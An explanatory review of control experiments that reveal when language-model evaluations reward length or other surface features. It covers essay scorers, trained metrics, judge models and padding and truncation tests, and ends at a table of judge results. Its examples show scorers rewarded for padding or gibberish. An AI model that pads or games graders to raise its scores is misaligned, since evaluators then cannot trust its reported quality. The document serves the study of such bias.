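# Control experiments that show when a language-model evaluation is measuring length or another surface feature

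## How can an evaluation measure the wrong thing?

An evaluation of a language model turns the model's text into a score. Developers use these scores to compare systems, decide which version to release and train the next one. They treat the score as a measure of a quality such as accuracy or helpfulness, but it often also depends on properties that nobody meant to measure. The best documented of these is the length of the text. Researchers detect this dependence with control experiments, in which they change one property of a text, or hold it fixed, and record what happens to the score.

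A surface feature is a property of a text that can change without changing what the text says, such as its length or its use of lists and emojis. The term is older than language models. *Scoring Essays Automatically Using Surface Features* (Kaplan, Wolff and colleagues, 1998) applied it to student essays, in a broader sense that included grammatical errors as well as the number of words. A length bias is a change in score caused by length alone, while content and quality stay the same. It can favor long or short answers.

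### The instruments

An evaluation instrument is whatever turns output into a score. Word-overlap formulas are the oldest kind still in wide use. BLEU, common in machine translation, and ROUGE, common in summarization, count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a reference text, usually written by a person. Trained metrics such as BLEURT and COMET are neural networks trained on human ratings to predict how good a text is, so they can give credit for a correct paraphrase that shares few words with the reference.

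A reward model learns from preference data, which record the answers people liked better, and scores new answers. Researchers use it mainly to train language models to give high-scoring answers. A judge model is a language model prompted to score answers. It can grade one answer (single-answer form) or pick the better of two answers to the same prompt (pairwise form). Researchers usually report pairwise results as a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a system's answer beats a baseline's. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points attached, that a person or a judge model can apply. Some leaderboards rank systems by the votes of human visitors, who choose between two answers.

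Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to sift 14,171 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and analyzed the 3,334 that dealt with generating text. About 95% used older automatic metrics. Judge models appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 but in 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation, which fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a judge model against human ratings. Yang and colleagues also found that researchers tend to use general-purpose metrics as a broad measure of quality without specifying which aspect of the text the metric should capture, which makes it hard to notice when a metric measures the wrong thing.

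### Reliability and validity

Even when researchers compare an instrument with human ratings, the comparison proves less than it seems to. Educational testing distinguishes reliability from validity. An instrument is reliable if repeated measurements of the same thing come out nearly the same, and valid if it measures what its makers claim it measures. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, connect reliability to random error, which makes results vary from one run to the next. They connect validity to systematic error, which pushes results the same way every time, so repeating the measurement will not expose it.

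Suppose a judge model grades a chatbot's answers about medicines on a ten-point rubric, with credit for the right dose, the main warnings and clear wording. An answer that has the right dose but leaves out a warning gets a 6. Someone then adds four irrelevant sentences about the history of the drug company, and the grade rises to 8, so two of the eight points came from padding. A second run gives 6 and 8 again, so the grader is still reliable. It may also agree well with doctors, because in an ordinary batch the answers that include every warning tend to be longer.

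*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers tend to assume ratings are valid when people rate items consistently under clear rules, though they may not be. Adding more judges does not help much either. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines an evaluation of a multi-agent system, in which several language models share a task. The evaluation was meant to count falsehoods that agents asserted, but its judge model flagged any statement incompatible with the truth, including an agent's report of a teammate's error. Three capable judges made the same mistake under the same scoring. The size of the error also varied with the treatment being tested, so it biased the comparison instead of just adding noise.

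A direct test of validity has to check both that the score changes when it should and that it stays the same when it should. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both checks on seven judge models, using short scientific claims. Some edits altered only a claim's formatting, register or word order. Others made the claim overreach its evidence, for instance by widening the population it covered or deleting a hedge, and three human annotators determined which edits had that effect. Both checks were needed because a judge that gave every claim the same grade would keep its verdict on all the harmless edits while missing every case of overreach. The researchers set each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. With those cut-offs, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits on average, but changed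 it on only 31.9% of the edits that caused overreach.

The 94.5% figure provides no information about length because Chen and colleagues left padding out of the harmless edits. They had planned to include it, but the annotators disagreed too often about whether a padded claim still made the same claim. Part of the difficulty was writing padding that adds no meaning, since phrases such as "as is well known" look like filler but assert something new.

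### Essay length and essay scores

The length problem arose in educational testing decades before it arose in language-model evaluation. In 1966 Ellis Page had a computer score 276 essays by high school students, using 32 measurable features. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020), in *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, report a multiple correlation of 0.65 between the features and human scores, so the features accounted for about 42% of the variation in those scores. Page called the quality of real interest a "trin", for intrinsic variable, and the stand-in that the computer could count a "prox", for approximation. For example, the share of uncommon words in an essay could be a prox for the writer's diction.

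Word count is about the easiest proxy for writing quality to compute, and it is surprisingly strong. Much of the evidence comes from e-rater, the essay scorer that the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organization, has used since 1999. *Beyond Essay Length* (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004) compared two versions on essays from TOEFL, an exam in English as a foreign language. The early version, e-rater99, explained little of the variation in human scores beyond what essay length already predicted. Its successor, e-rater01, did significantly better and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of the vocabulary.

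The comparison with length revealed the weakness of e-rater99. Agreement with human raters would not have been enough, because, as Attali and Burstein (2006) explain in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, a program that considers only essay length can agree with the raters almost as well as they agree with one another. "Clearly, such a system is not valid," they add. Their own system shows that length can still affect a measure that has been corrected for it. Raw error counts rise with length, so e-rater V.2 divides them by the number of words, but it first adds one to every count to reduce skew in the distribution. An error-free essay of 200 words therefore gets an error rate of 1 in 200, while an error-free essay of 500 words gets a rate of 1 in 500.

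Scores don't have to depend on length to be reliable, though. When Attali (2007) weighted e-rater's features equally in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, the scores remained highly reliable and correlated significantly less with length.

It is harder to say how much length ought to matter, since people who write well under time pressure may also write more. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman gathered figures from College Board reports and from tests at MIT. Length predicted 40–60% of the variation in scores for essays written in 25 minutes, about 20% when students had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. Perelman is a determined critic of automated scoring, and the figures come from different tests and students, but the large drop suggests that a correlation between length and score depends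 partly on the task, not only on the scoring method.

Human raters also tend to give longer texts higher scores, sometimes more strongly than a model does. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that on one collection of student essays, human scores had a correlation of 0.71 with word count, against 0.47 for scores from Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model. This is some evidence that a model doesn't necessarily exaggerate the length preference of its human raters. It is weak evidence that the model judges essays better, because random noise in its scores would also lower the correlation.

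### Confounders and mediators

A correlation between length and score does not establish a length bias. An answer with more content needs more words and often deserves a higher score, so long answers will score higher on average even if length itself has no effect on the score. Content is a confounder here, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the score and so creates a misleading association between them.

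Now suppose a developer wants to know whether a new system is better than an old one, and the new system writes longer answers. The supposed cause is now the choice of system rather than length. Arrows run from system to length to score, and from system to content to score, so length is a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts. The arrow from content to length also remains, so some of the extra words may be what makes the new system better.

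Which diagram applies matters in practice. Researchers usually handle a confounder by comparing only cases that are alike in it, or by subtracting its estimated effect. But *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies in medicine, cautions that matching on a variable on the causal path can itself introduce bias. Whether to remove the effect of length therefore depends on what the evaluation is for. The guide also notes that adjusting for an imprecisely measured confounder leaves some confounding behind. This is a problem for text because content, unlike length, has no exact measure.

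### Negative and positive controls

Experimenters can avoid part of this difficulty by building cases whose correct result they know beforehand. A laboratory that tests blood for a virus will also run the test on plain water. If the water tests positive, something has contaminated the samples or the test is faulty. The water is a negative control, a case that should show no effect. The laboratory also tests a sample known to contain the virus, since a test that never detects anything would pass the water check. That sample is a positive control, a case with a real effect that a working test must detect.

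*Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) explains how to use the idea in epidemiology, where researchers often study people whose treatment they did not assign. If vaccinated people die of influenza less often than unvaccinated people, the vaccine may protect them, or healthier and more careful people may be more likely to get vaccinated. Broken bones can serve as a negative control because health and caution can prevent them but the vaccine cannot. If vaccinated people also break fewer bones, the two groups probably differed before vaccination.

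*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates the two conditions for a valid negative control in this tradition. The control must have no causal link to the variable under study, and it must share the sources of bias that worry the researcher. The second condition is easy to forget when designing tests for text. A blank answer deserves no points, but it cannot reveal a length bias because it has no length to reward. A correct answer with four irrelevant sentences added can reveal one. For a positive control, one could take the same answer and multiply the dose it gives by ten. This hardly changes the length, and any grader that reads the answer must lower the grade.

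Controls can also mislead. *Negative controls*, a review of the method's caveats, notes that a control may fail for reasons other than the suspected bias, such as measurement error, and that a clean result may hide two biases that cancel. For example, a grader might add a point for the length of the padding and subtract one for its irrelevance, so the total would stay the same and the grader would appear to ignore the padding. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to specify in advance what they will count as a null result. This matters for judge models because their grades can vary a little from run to run even when the text is unchanged.

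### Three faults

Published evaluations use controls to detect three faults. The simplest is a score that changes with a surface feature, for example when padding an answer raises its grade from 6 to 8. An experimenter can test for this by changing the feature while keeping the content the same, or by measuring how well the feature alone predicts the score.

An evaluation can also give an answer credit whether or not it responds to the task. Early examples come from essay scoring. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) had people write essays to trick the scoring program into giving them a higher or lower score than they deserved. Later versions of the program passed essays with suspicious repetition to human raters. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) submitted 38 essays of computer-generated gibberish to a practice site for the GRE, a graduate admissions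 test. None scored below 4 on the six-point scale. Sixteen got a 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit of 1,000. The program seems to have both rewarded length and ignored meaning, since a program that scored meaning would have given the gibberish the lowest score at any length.

A fault in an evaluation is hardest to see when two parts share the same bias, because their agreement looks like confirmation. *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL CBT Essays* examined human ratings on six separate criteria, which correlated with one another and with the overall score. Much of the correlation came from essay length, which affected all the ratings. A reader who didn't know this could have taken the ratings for six views of the same underlying skill.

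A similar problem may affect the human votes that researchers use to test judge models. MT-Bench is a set of chat questions with votes on pairs of answers, and Chen and colleagues tried to predict the votes from surface features alone, such as punctuation, formatting and short runs of characters. Their predictor matched 67.4% of the votes, where guessing would match half. They could not tell whether the voters liked those surface features, particularly longer answers, or whether the labels leak in some other way. Either way, a judge model with the same leaning would agree with many of the voters without assessing what the answers said.

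## How can existing data show that a score depends on length?

If an evaluation favors long answers, its past scores will usually show it, so researchers can check for this without generating new text. They need the existing outputs and each one's score and word count. The checks range from a simple plot to a regression, and the later ones generally rule out more explanations. For a few metrics, researchers don't need data because the dependence on length follows from the formula.

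### The type-token ratio

The type-token ratio, a common measure of how varied a text's vocabulary is, divides the number of distinct words (types) by the total number of words (tokens). Labbé, Labbé and Savoy (2026), in *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?*, give the example "I saw a man with a saw", which has seven tokens and five types, so its ratio is 0.71.

Suppose a text of 100 words contains 70 distinct ones, so the ratio of distinct words to total words is 0.70. If someone pastes in the same text again, the total rises to 200 but the number of distinct words stays at 70, and the ratio falls to 0.35 even though the writer's vocabulary hasn't changed. The ratio also falls in ordinary writing, though less sharply, because new words become rarer as a text goes on. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) derives the decline from Heaps' law, an empirical regularity in which the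 number of distinct words grows in proportion to L^β, where L is the length of the text and β is less than 1. Dividing by L gives a ratio proportional to L^(β−1), which falls as L grows. If β were 0.5, a text four times as long would have half the ratio.

The effect is large enough to matter in real comparisons. In the first US presidential debate of 2024, Trump used 1,184 distinct words out of 8,064, and Biden used 1,193 out of 6,729. Trump's ratio of distinct to total words is lower, at 0.147 against Biden's 0.177, partly because he spoke more. Labbé and colleagues estimate that at Biden's length Trump would have used 1,062 distinct words, for a ratio of 0.158. Length therefore accounts for a little over a third of the gap.

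Adjusting for length can introduce its own error. An older method draws words at random from the longer text until the sample is as long as the shorter text. For Trump's side of this debate, the method overestimated the vocabulary by more than 10% around the middle of the transcript. This happened because speakers stay on a topic for a while and repeat its words, while a random sample mixes words from every topic and so contains more distinct words.

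Measures of repetition in language-model output also depend on length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares news articles with six language models' summaries of them. One of its measures is the compression ratio, a text's original size divided by its compressed size. Repetitive text compresses more, so a high ratio means more repetition. The articles averaged 452 words and had a ratio of 2.62, which made the journalists look more repetitive than five of the six models, whose summaries averaged between 55 and 133 words. The researchers then cut all the texts on each news story to the length of the shortest. The ratio for the articles fell to 2.27, lower than the ratio for any of the six models.

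Truncation hides any repetition that occurs late in a long text, and adding a system with shorter outputs means recomputing every system's scores. A moving-average type-token ratio avoids some of these problems by calculating the ratio in fixed-size windows and averaging the results.

### Plots and correlations

Trained metrics and judge models have no simple formula to inspect, so researchers must look for the dependence in the scores. The easiest first step is to plot each output's score against its length. A plot can reveal patterns that a single number would hide. For example, if scores rise until about 200 words and then fall, the overall correlation may be close to zero even though length matters throughout.

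In a scatter plot of score against length, it also helps to give each system its own color. One system may write mostly short answers that score low, and another mostly long answers that score high. Length and score will then correlate strongly across all the points, even if longer answers score no better than shorter ones from the same system.

A raw correlation reduces the plot to a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It is most informative when compared with the correlation between length and human ratings. A metric that predicts human ratings well will reproduce much of any correlation those ratings have with length, so a correlation of 0.4 is stronger evidence that the metric is measuring length if the human figure is zero than if it is also 0.4.

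A small sample can be misleading about whether people prefer longer or shorter replies. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) tests whether an evaluator can use a language model's internal activity to predict which of two replies people prefer. In an early version of the work, which used 500 pairs, the rejected replies were longer on average. In the full test set of 8,552 pairs, people preferred the longer reply 52.9% of the time.

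Neither a plot nor a correlation can separate a length bias from the effect of better content.

### Length-only baselines

A length-only baseline is a predictor that uses only the length of the output. If a complicated metric predicts human ratings no better than a word count, its agreement with people is poor evidence that it measures anything other than length. Chodorow and Burstein made an early comparison of this kind between e-rater and essay length, and researchers have since applied the baseline to hallucination detectors.

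For a rating on a scale, the baseline can be a regression on word count, fitted to one part of the data and tested on the rest. For pairs of answers, it can be a rule that always chooses the longer one. In the study of internal activity, the evaluator clearly beat this baseline. It matched people's preferences in about 65% of pairs, while choosing the longer reply matched them in 52.9%. The evaluator may still use length, but length cannot explain most of its success.

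The strength of a length-only baseline depends heavily on how the dataset was assembled. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which people choose between two model-written descriptions of the emotions in a video clip. Guessing their choices scores roughly 50 out of 100. A length-only baseline scored 79.7 on the first release but only 56.1 on the second. The first release had descriptions from two models, and in all but one of its pairs the lengths differed by at least 15%. A baseline that used only which model wrote each description also scored 79.7 on that release, so the data cannot show whether people preferred longer descriptions or one model's work.

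In the original pairs of *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubrics with pairwise preferences, the longer output was also the higher-quality one 99.3% of the time. Human judges picked the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time, so a rule of always choosing the longer output would have scored far higher than they did. Length and quality were so closely aligned in these pairs that the totals could hardly separate them, so the rule's higher score wouldn't show that it judges quality better than people do. To separate the two, the researchers had to generate new outputs with the length difference reversed.

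If a metric and a word-count baseline each get 65% of pairs right, that doesn't prove that the metric relies on length, because they may be getting different pairs right. The most informative pairs are those in which people preferred the shorter answer, because a metric that simply followed length would get nearly all of them wrong.

### Trained metrics against simple measures

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) reports a broad comparison of this kind for trained metrics that score summaries and dialogue without a human-written reference. These metrics predate the widespread use of judge models, but the same design applies directly to judge models.

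Durmus and colleagues called a simple measure a spurious correlate if it correlates with human ratings in the available data but would not do so in a carefully constructed test set. In one of their examples, a dataset contains only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would do extremely well on this dataset without measuring the quality of a conversation. To look for such cases, they calculated how well each trained metric and the simple measures correlated with human ratings, and how strongly the trained metrics correlated with the simple measures.

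For summaries, the researchers studied faithfulness, meaning that the summary says only what the article supports. Their main simple measure was density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. The same reasoning applies to density as to length, since copying usually keeps a summary faithful but doesn't guarantee it. Using human ratings of 16 summarization systems, the researchers found that a trained metric called FactCC had a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings and 0.59 with density. Another trained metric, DAE, had correlations of 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE and significantly better than FactCC.

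For dialogue, they used the length of the reply and its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model. Neither measure uses what the other speaker said. The table shows how three trained metrics correlate with human ratings and with reply length on three sets of conversations.

| Metric | Compared with | PersonaChat | TopicalChat | DailyDialog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
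| USL-H | Human ratings | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| USL-H | Length | 0.51 | 0.36 | −0.21 |
| DialogRPT | Human ratings | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| DialogRPT | Length | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| MAUDE | Human ratings | 0.30 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| MAUDE | Length | −0.09 | −0.19 | 0.10 |

In eight of the nine cases, the metric correlated more strongly with length, positively or negatively, than with the human ratings. The exception was MAUDE on PersonaChat, which correlated more strongly with perplexity (0.37) than with the ratings. A simple combination of length and perplexity predicted the ratings on TopicalChat significantly better than any of the trained metrics, and came close to the best of them on PersonaChat. These correlations don't establish that length determined the scores. USL-H tended to score longer replies higher in two datasets and lower in the third, so its scores cannot have depended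 on length alone.

The researchers then checked whether the problem would lead someone to choose the wrong system. Across all pairs of summarization systems, density identified the more faithful one 81.0% of the time, DAE 80.4% and FactCC 78.9%. But many of those pairs compared a system that copies a lot with one that copies little. When the researchers compared only systems that copied little and still earned high faithfulness ratings, accuracy fell to 40.5% for density, 37.9% for DAE and 38.3% for FactCC, all below the 50% expected by chance. Some decline was to be expected, because the systems in this group had similar human ratings and would have been hard for any metric to rank.

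Their proposed fix suggests that this was not the whole explanation. They trained a new faithfulness metric with an added component that was trained to predict density from the metric's internal representation, and they adjusted the representation to make that prediction fail. The new metric's correlation with density was only 0.28. It ranked 85.3% of all pairs correctly. In the difficult group it ranked 59.2% correctly, compared with 27.7% for the same model without the added component. That is a large improvement, but still not much better than chance.

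### Comparisons at equal length

Restricting the comparison to systems that copy little is an example of banding. To apply banding to length, a researcher sorts outputs into length bands and compares systems only within each band. Suppose that for both system A and system B, short answers score 0.50 on average and long answers score 0.70. System A writes long answers 80% of the time and system B only 20%.

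| System | Short answers | Long answers | Share of long answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 80% | 0.66 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 20% | 0.54 |

A's total is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66, and B's is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.54. The two systems score the same within each length band, so A's overall lead of 0.12 comes entirely from the difference in how often they write long answers.

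Banding makes no assumption about the shape of the relationship between length and score, but it requires enough answers from both systems in every band. If a band is wide, A's answers may still be longer than B's within it, so length can still affect the comparison. Banding also can't show whether A's lead is deserved, because the extra words may be what makes A's answers better.

Bands can also show whether a preference grows with the difference in length. *JudgmentBench* divided its human comparisons into four bands by the difference in word count between the two outputs. If the judges were choosing the longer text because of its length, they should have chosen it more often when the difference was larger. *JudgmentBench* found no clear increase (p = 0.206). This is some evidence against a simple length preference, but the test could have missed a weak trend.

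Matching is a finer form of banding that pairs each output with another of nearly the same length, ideally for the same prompt. In their audit of emotion descriptions, Yang, Ma and colleagues kept only pairs whose lengths differed by less than 15% of the longer description, which left 310 of the 1,625 usable pairs in the second release. The length-only baseline's score fell from 56.1 to 40.0, so matching had removed the advantage of knowing the length.

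Matching the pairs did not remove the advantage of knowing the source. A baseline that used only the identity of the model behind each description scored 65.5 on all pairs and 63.6 on the matched ones. Judge models that the researchers trained for the task scored at most a couple of points higher. People preferred some models' descriptions far more often than others', with win rates from 32% to 79%, and a simple classifier could identify the source from the wording 99.5% of the time. A judge could therefore learn which models usually win and choose by source, without checking the descriptions against the video.

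The audit tested the trained judges on the 552 pairs in which people had preferred the description from the usually less popular model. The judges scored between 20 and 42, well below chance. A length-matched comparison rules out only length, because two texts of 200 words can still differ in style, formatting or tone.

Matching answers by length also discards data, and the remaining answers may be unusual. If a system normally writes 500 words, its 150-word answers are probably responses to easy questions, and a comparison based on them is weak evidence of how it usually performs.

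### Regression and partial correlation

Regression can use all the outputs at once. To compare two systems, a researcher can fit an equation such as

score = constant + D × system + k × log(length)

where "system" is 1 for A and 0 for B. D then estimates the difference between A and B at equal length. The logarithm reflects the assumption that 50 extra words matter more in an answer of 100 words than in one of 1,000. The researcher fits the equation with and without the length term and compares the two values of D. In the banded example, D would be 0.12 without any information about length and zero once the equation included a term for long answers. Chat leaderboards use a related method to correct win rates.

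Regression uses all the data, but it requires a stronger assumption about the shape of the relationship between length and score. If all of system A's answers exceed 300 words and all of system B's are under 200, the regression will still produce an estimate, but only by extending a line into a range where one of the systems has no data. A plot or a table of length bands would show the gap immediately.

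When the question is whether a metric agrees with people for reasons other than length, the usual tool is partial correlation. Let *a* be the correlation between the metric and human ratings, *b* the correlation between the metric and length, and *c* the correlation between human ratings and length. The partial correlation is

(a − b × c) / √[(1 − b²) × (1 − c²)]

The product b × c is the correlation that the metric and the ratings would have if they were related only through their linear relationships with length. The numerator subtracts this product, and the denominator rescales the remainder. Fitting a straight line from length to each score and correlating the errors of the two fits gives the same answer.

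Length can account for all of a metric's linear correlation with human ratings, even when that correlation is a respectable-looking 0.45. If the metric has a correlation of 0.75 with length and the ratings have a correlation of 0.60 with length, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.45 − 0.75 × 0.60 = 0. The partial correlation is then also zero, so the metric has no linear agreement with people beyond what length predicts. If the metric's correlation with the ratings were 0.60 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.15 / 0.53, or about 0.28.

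Adjusting for length can also rule it out as the main explanation. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people and two small judge models rated 300 answers. The people agreed closely with one another, but the correlation between their average rating and the judge's was only 0.275 for Llama-3-8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the effect of length changed these figures to 0.265 and 0.364. The Qwen figure rose because people rated longer answers slightly higher, while Qwen rated them slightly lower. Length therefore explains little of the disagreement between people and judges in this experiment. However, half of the answers were no more than 77 characters long, so the result may not apply to the long answers of current chatbots.

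Controlling for length also removes some of the content associated with it, so a partial correlation of zero does not prove that the metric responds to length itself. The opposite error can also occur, where the adjustment leaves a false effect behind.

Word count measures length almost perfectly, but length may be only a proxy for the feature that affects the scores. Suppose a metric and a group of raters both give higher scores to answers that look thorough. The metric, the ratings and the word count each correlate at 0.8 with how thorough an answer looks, and are otherwise unrelated. Each pair then correlates at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the partial correlation between the metric and the ratings, controlling for word count, is (0.64 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.39. A researcher could easily report this as agreement that goes beyond length, even though it comes entirely from how thorough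 the answers look.

Collecting more data makes this mistake more likely. The leftover correlation stays at about 0.39 while the random error around it shrinks, so the correlation is more likely to pass a significance test and be mistaken for a real effect. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that the false-positive rate could approach 100% when samples were large and the control variable was only moderately reliable.

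### Length checks in a study of clinical vignettes

Because these methods fail in different ways, it makes sense to use several. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. The researchers had 11 language models write clinical vignettes (short patient descriptions used in training and research) about 500 fictional people with post-traumatic stress disorder. In the full condition, the prompt included a diagram of the psychological processes that maintain the person's disorder, while in the barest condition it gave only demographic details.

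A judge model then marked whether each vignette showed particular components of the disorder, and it found more of them in the full condition. The difference could have been due to length, since the longer prompt may have produced longer vignettes, which have more chances to mention any given component.

Oren and colleagues first measured the length of the vignettes themselves, which averaged 753 words in the full condition and 682 in the barest one. Counts of all the text processed, including prompts, differed roughly fivefold between the conditions and so greatly overstated the difference in vignette length. Two of the ten models in this analysis wrote shorter vignettes with the full prompt.

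They then ran a regression for each component, with and without the logarithm of the word count. They also separately compared vignettes about the same person that were nearly equal in length. The median length difference in the 4,935 matched pairs was 16 words. The matched results in the table are standardized effects, calculated as the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

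| Component | Effect without length | Effect with length | Share retained | Standardized effect in matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coping strategies | 0.429 | 0.396 | 92.4% | 0.72 |
| Negative beliefs | 0.332 | 0.311 | 93.7% | 0.53 |
| Sense of current threat | 0.073 | 0.025 | 34.9% | 0.03 |

The effects on coping strategies and negative beliefs barely changed in the regression and remained substantial in the matched pairs, so length is a poor explanation for them. The effect on the sense of threat shrank by about 65% in the regression and almost disappeared under matching, where its standardized value fell from 0.27 to 0.03. Reporting this result makes the other two more credible, because it shows that the checks could remove an effect.

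The researchers argue that length is a mediator because a prompt that calls for a sense of threat leads the model to describe the threat, which takes words. Cutting those words would remove the content the judge was scoring. Other evidence makes this plausible. In a smaller sample, two clinical experts who did not know which condition each vignette came from found a sense of threat in 86% of the full vignettes and 19% of the barest ones. A difference of about 10% in length seems unlikely to produce a gap that wide.

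But the regression and the matching cannot confirm the argument, because a judge that was simply more inclined to mark threat as present in longer texts would produce much the same scores. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to lengthen a vignette without adding any threat and have the judge mark it again.

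## Do automatic judges reward length when the content stays the same?

Regression and matching use existing texts. A more direct test changes the length of a text and scores it again. Both versions answer the same question, which rules out most alternative explanations. The main one left is that the score changed because of something else in the edit, since adding a hundred words to an answer always changes more than its length. Each way of changing length has its own flaw, and published results differ partly because researchers chose different edits.

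### Four ways to change length

An 80-word version of the chatbot's answer about a medicine gives the dose and the main warning. An experimenter could pad it to 160 words with irrelevant filler. If the original text stays intact, any change in score comes from the added words. But filler makes the answer slightly worse, and the penalty it deserves can cancel out a reward for length. Filler that stays on topic annoys readers less, but Chen and colleagues found it hard to write without adding meaning.

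Stating the dose and the warning twice would also double the length without adding information. But repetition is an obvious flaw, so a judge model could penalize it every time and still reward the subtler wordiness that language models actually produce.

Truncation shortens an answer by deleting its end. It avoids adding a rewriting model's style to the text, but it also removes content. If the answer ended with an important warning, the truncated version deserves a lower score, so the drop isn't evidence of length bias.

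The experimenter could also ask a language model to express the same content in 40 or 160 words. This method gives the most natural texts, but the model may also correct spelling, add headings or drop a hedge, and any of these changes may affect the score.

### The first tests of judge models

A preference for longer answers is usually called verbosity bias. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested for it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took answers that contained lists, repeated the list items, and had judge models compare the longer answers with the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the longer version more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%.

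The judges always declared a tie when they compared two identical answers, but this negative control could not have revealed a length bias because the answers were also the same length. GPT-4's good result shows only that it usually noticed repeated list items, not that it ignores length in general.

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, objected that such tests covered only narrow tasks and never compared the judges with people. They first had a small language model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of these answers, and a pair counted as a draw if swapping the order changed the verdict. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. But nobody had edited the answers to keep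 their content the same, so the longer ones may have been better.

The researchers therefore turned to HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices between two versions of a conversation with an AI assistant. GPT-4 agreed with people often when they had chosen the longer version and much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. To turn this into a number, Saito and colleagues subtracted one rate of disagreement from the other:

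bias = P(judge disagrees | people chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | people chose the longer)

A judge that is wrong equally often in both cases scores zero, and one that favors shorter answers scores below zero. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. The gap between the two judges is much smaller here than in the repeated-list test, where GPT-4 looked nearly immune.

Saito and colleagues acknowledge that their measure records which answer is longer but not by how much. Suppose a judge agrees with people far more often when two answers differ greatly in length than when they are similar in length, whether people preferred the longer or the shorter one. Length then clearly affects the judge's accuracy, but the measure is near zero. They recommend reporting the measure with a plot of agreement against the difference in length.

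The measure can also overstate length bias. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, and people pick the better answer 80% of the time, whether it is long or short. A perfect judge would disagree with them in 37% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer, but in only 10% of the pairs where they chose the longer one. It would get a bias score of 0.27 without any length bias, because people are more often wrong when they choose the shorter answer. So GPT-4's score of 0.328 is not good evidence of how biased it was. The comparison between the two judges is safer. Random errors pull the score toward zero, so GPT-3.5's higher score is unlikely to come from its being a noisier judge.

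### Padding and truncation together

A padding test alone cannot distinguish a careful judge from one that responds to neither length nor quality, since neither will favor the padded answer. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) therefore paired it with a truncation test. For the padding test, a language model was told to elaborate on 50 short answers without adding new facts, which raised their average length from 64 words to 178. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length at a sentence boundary.

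Padding adds length without quality, while truncation removes both. Three kinds of judge should therefore produce three different patterns.

| Kind of judge | Padded answer against original | Complete answer against truncated |
|---|---|---|
| Follows length | Prefers the padded answer | Nearly always prefers the complete answer |
| Follows quality | Ties, or prefers the original | Nearly always prefers the complete answer |
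| Indifferent to both | No preference | Right about half the time |

The truncation test is a positive control. It cannot distinguish a judge that rewards length from one that rewards quality, because both should choose the complete answer.

Soumik ran both tests on five judge models. The padding bias is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so it ranges from −1 to +1. The table gives this bias for a basic prompt, for a prompt that requires step-by-step reasoning, and for a combined prompt that adds a rubric and has the judge compare each pair in both orders. It gives truncation accuracy for the basic prompt only.

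| Judge | Padding bias, basic | Padding bias, reasoning | Padding bias, combined | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

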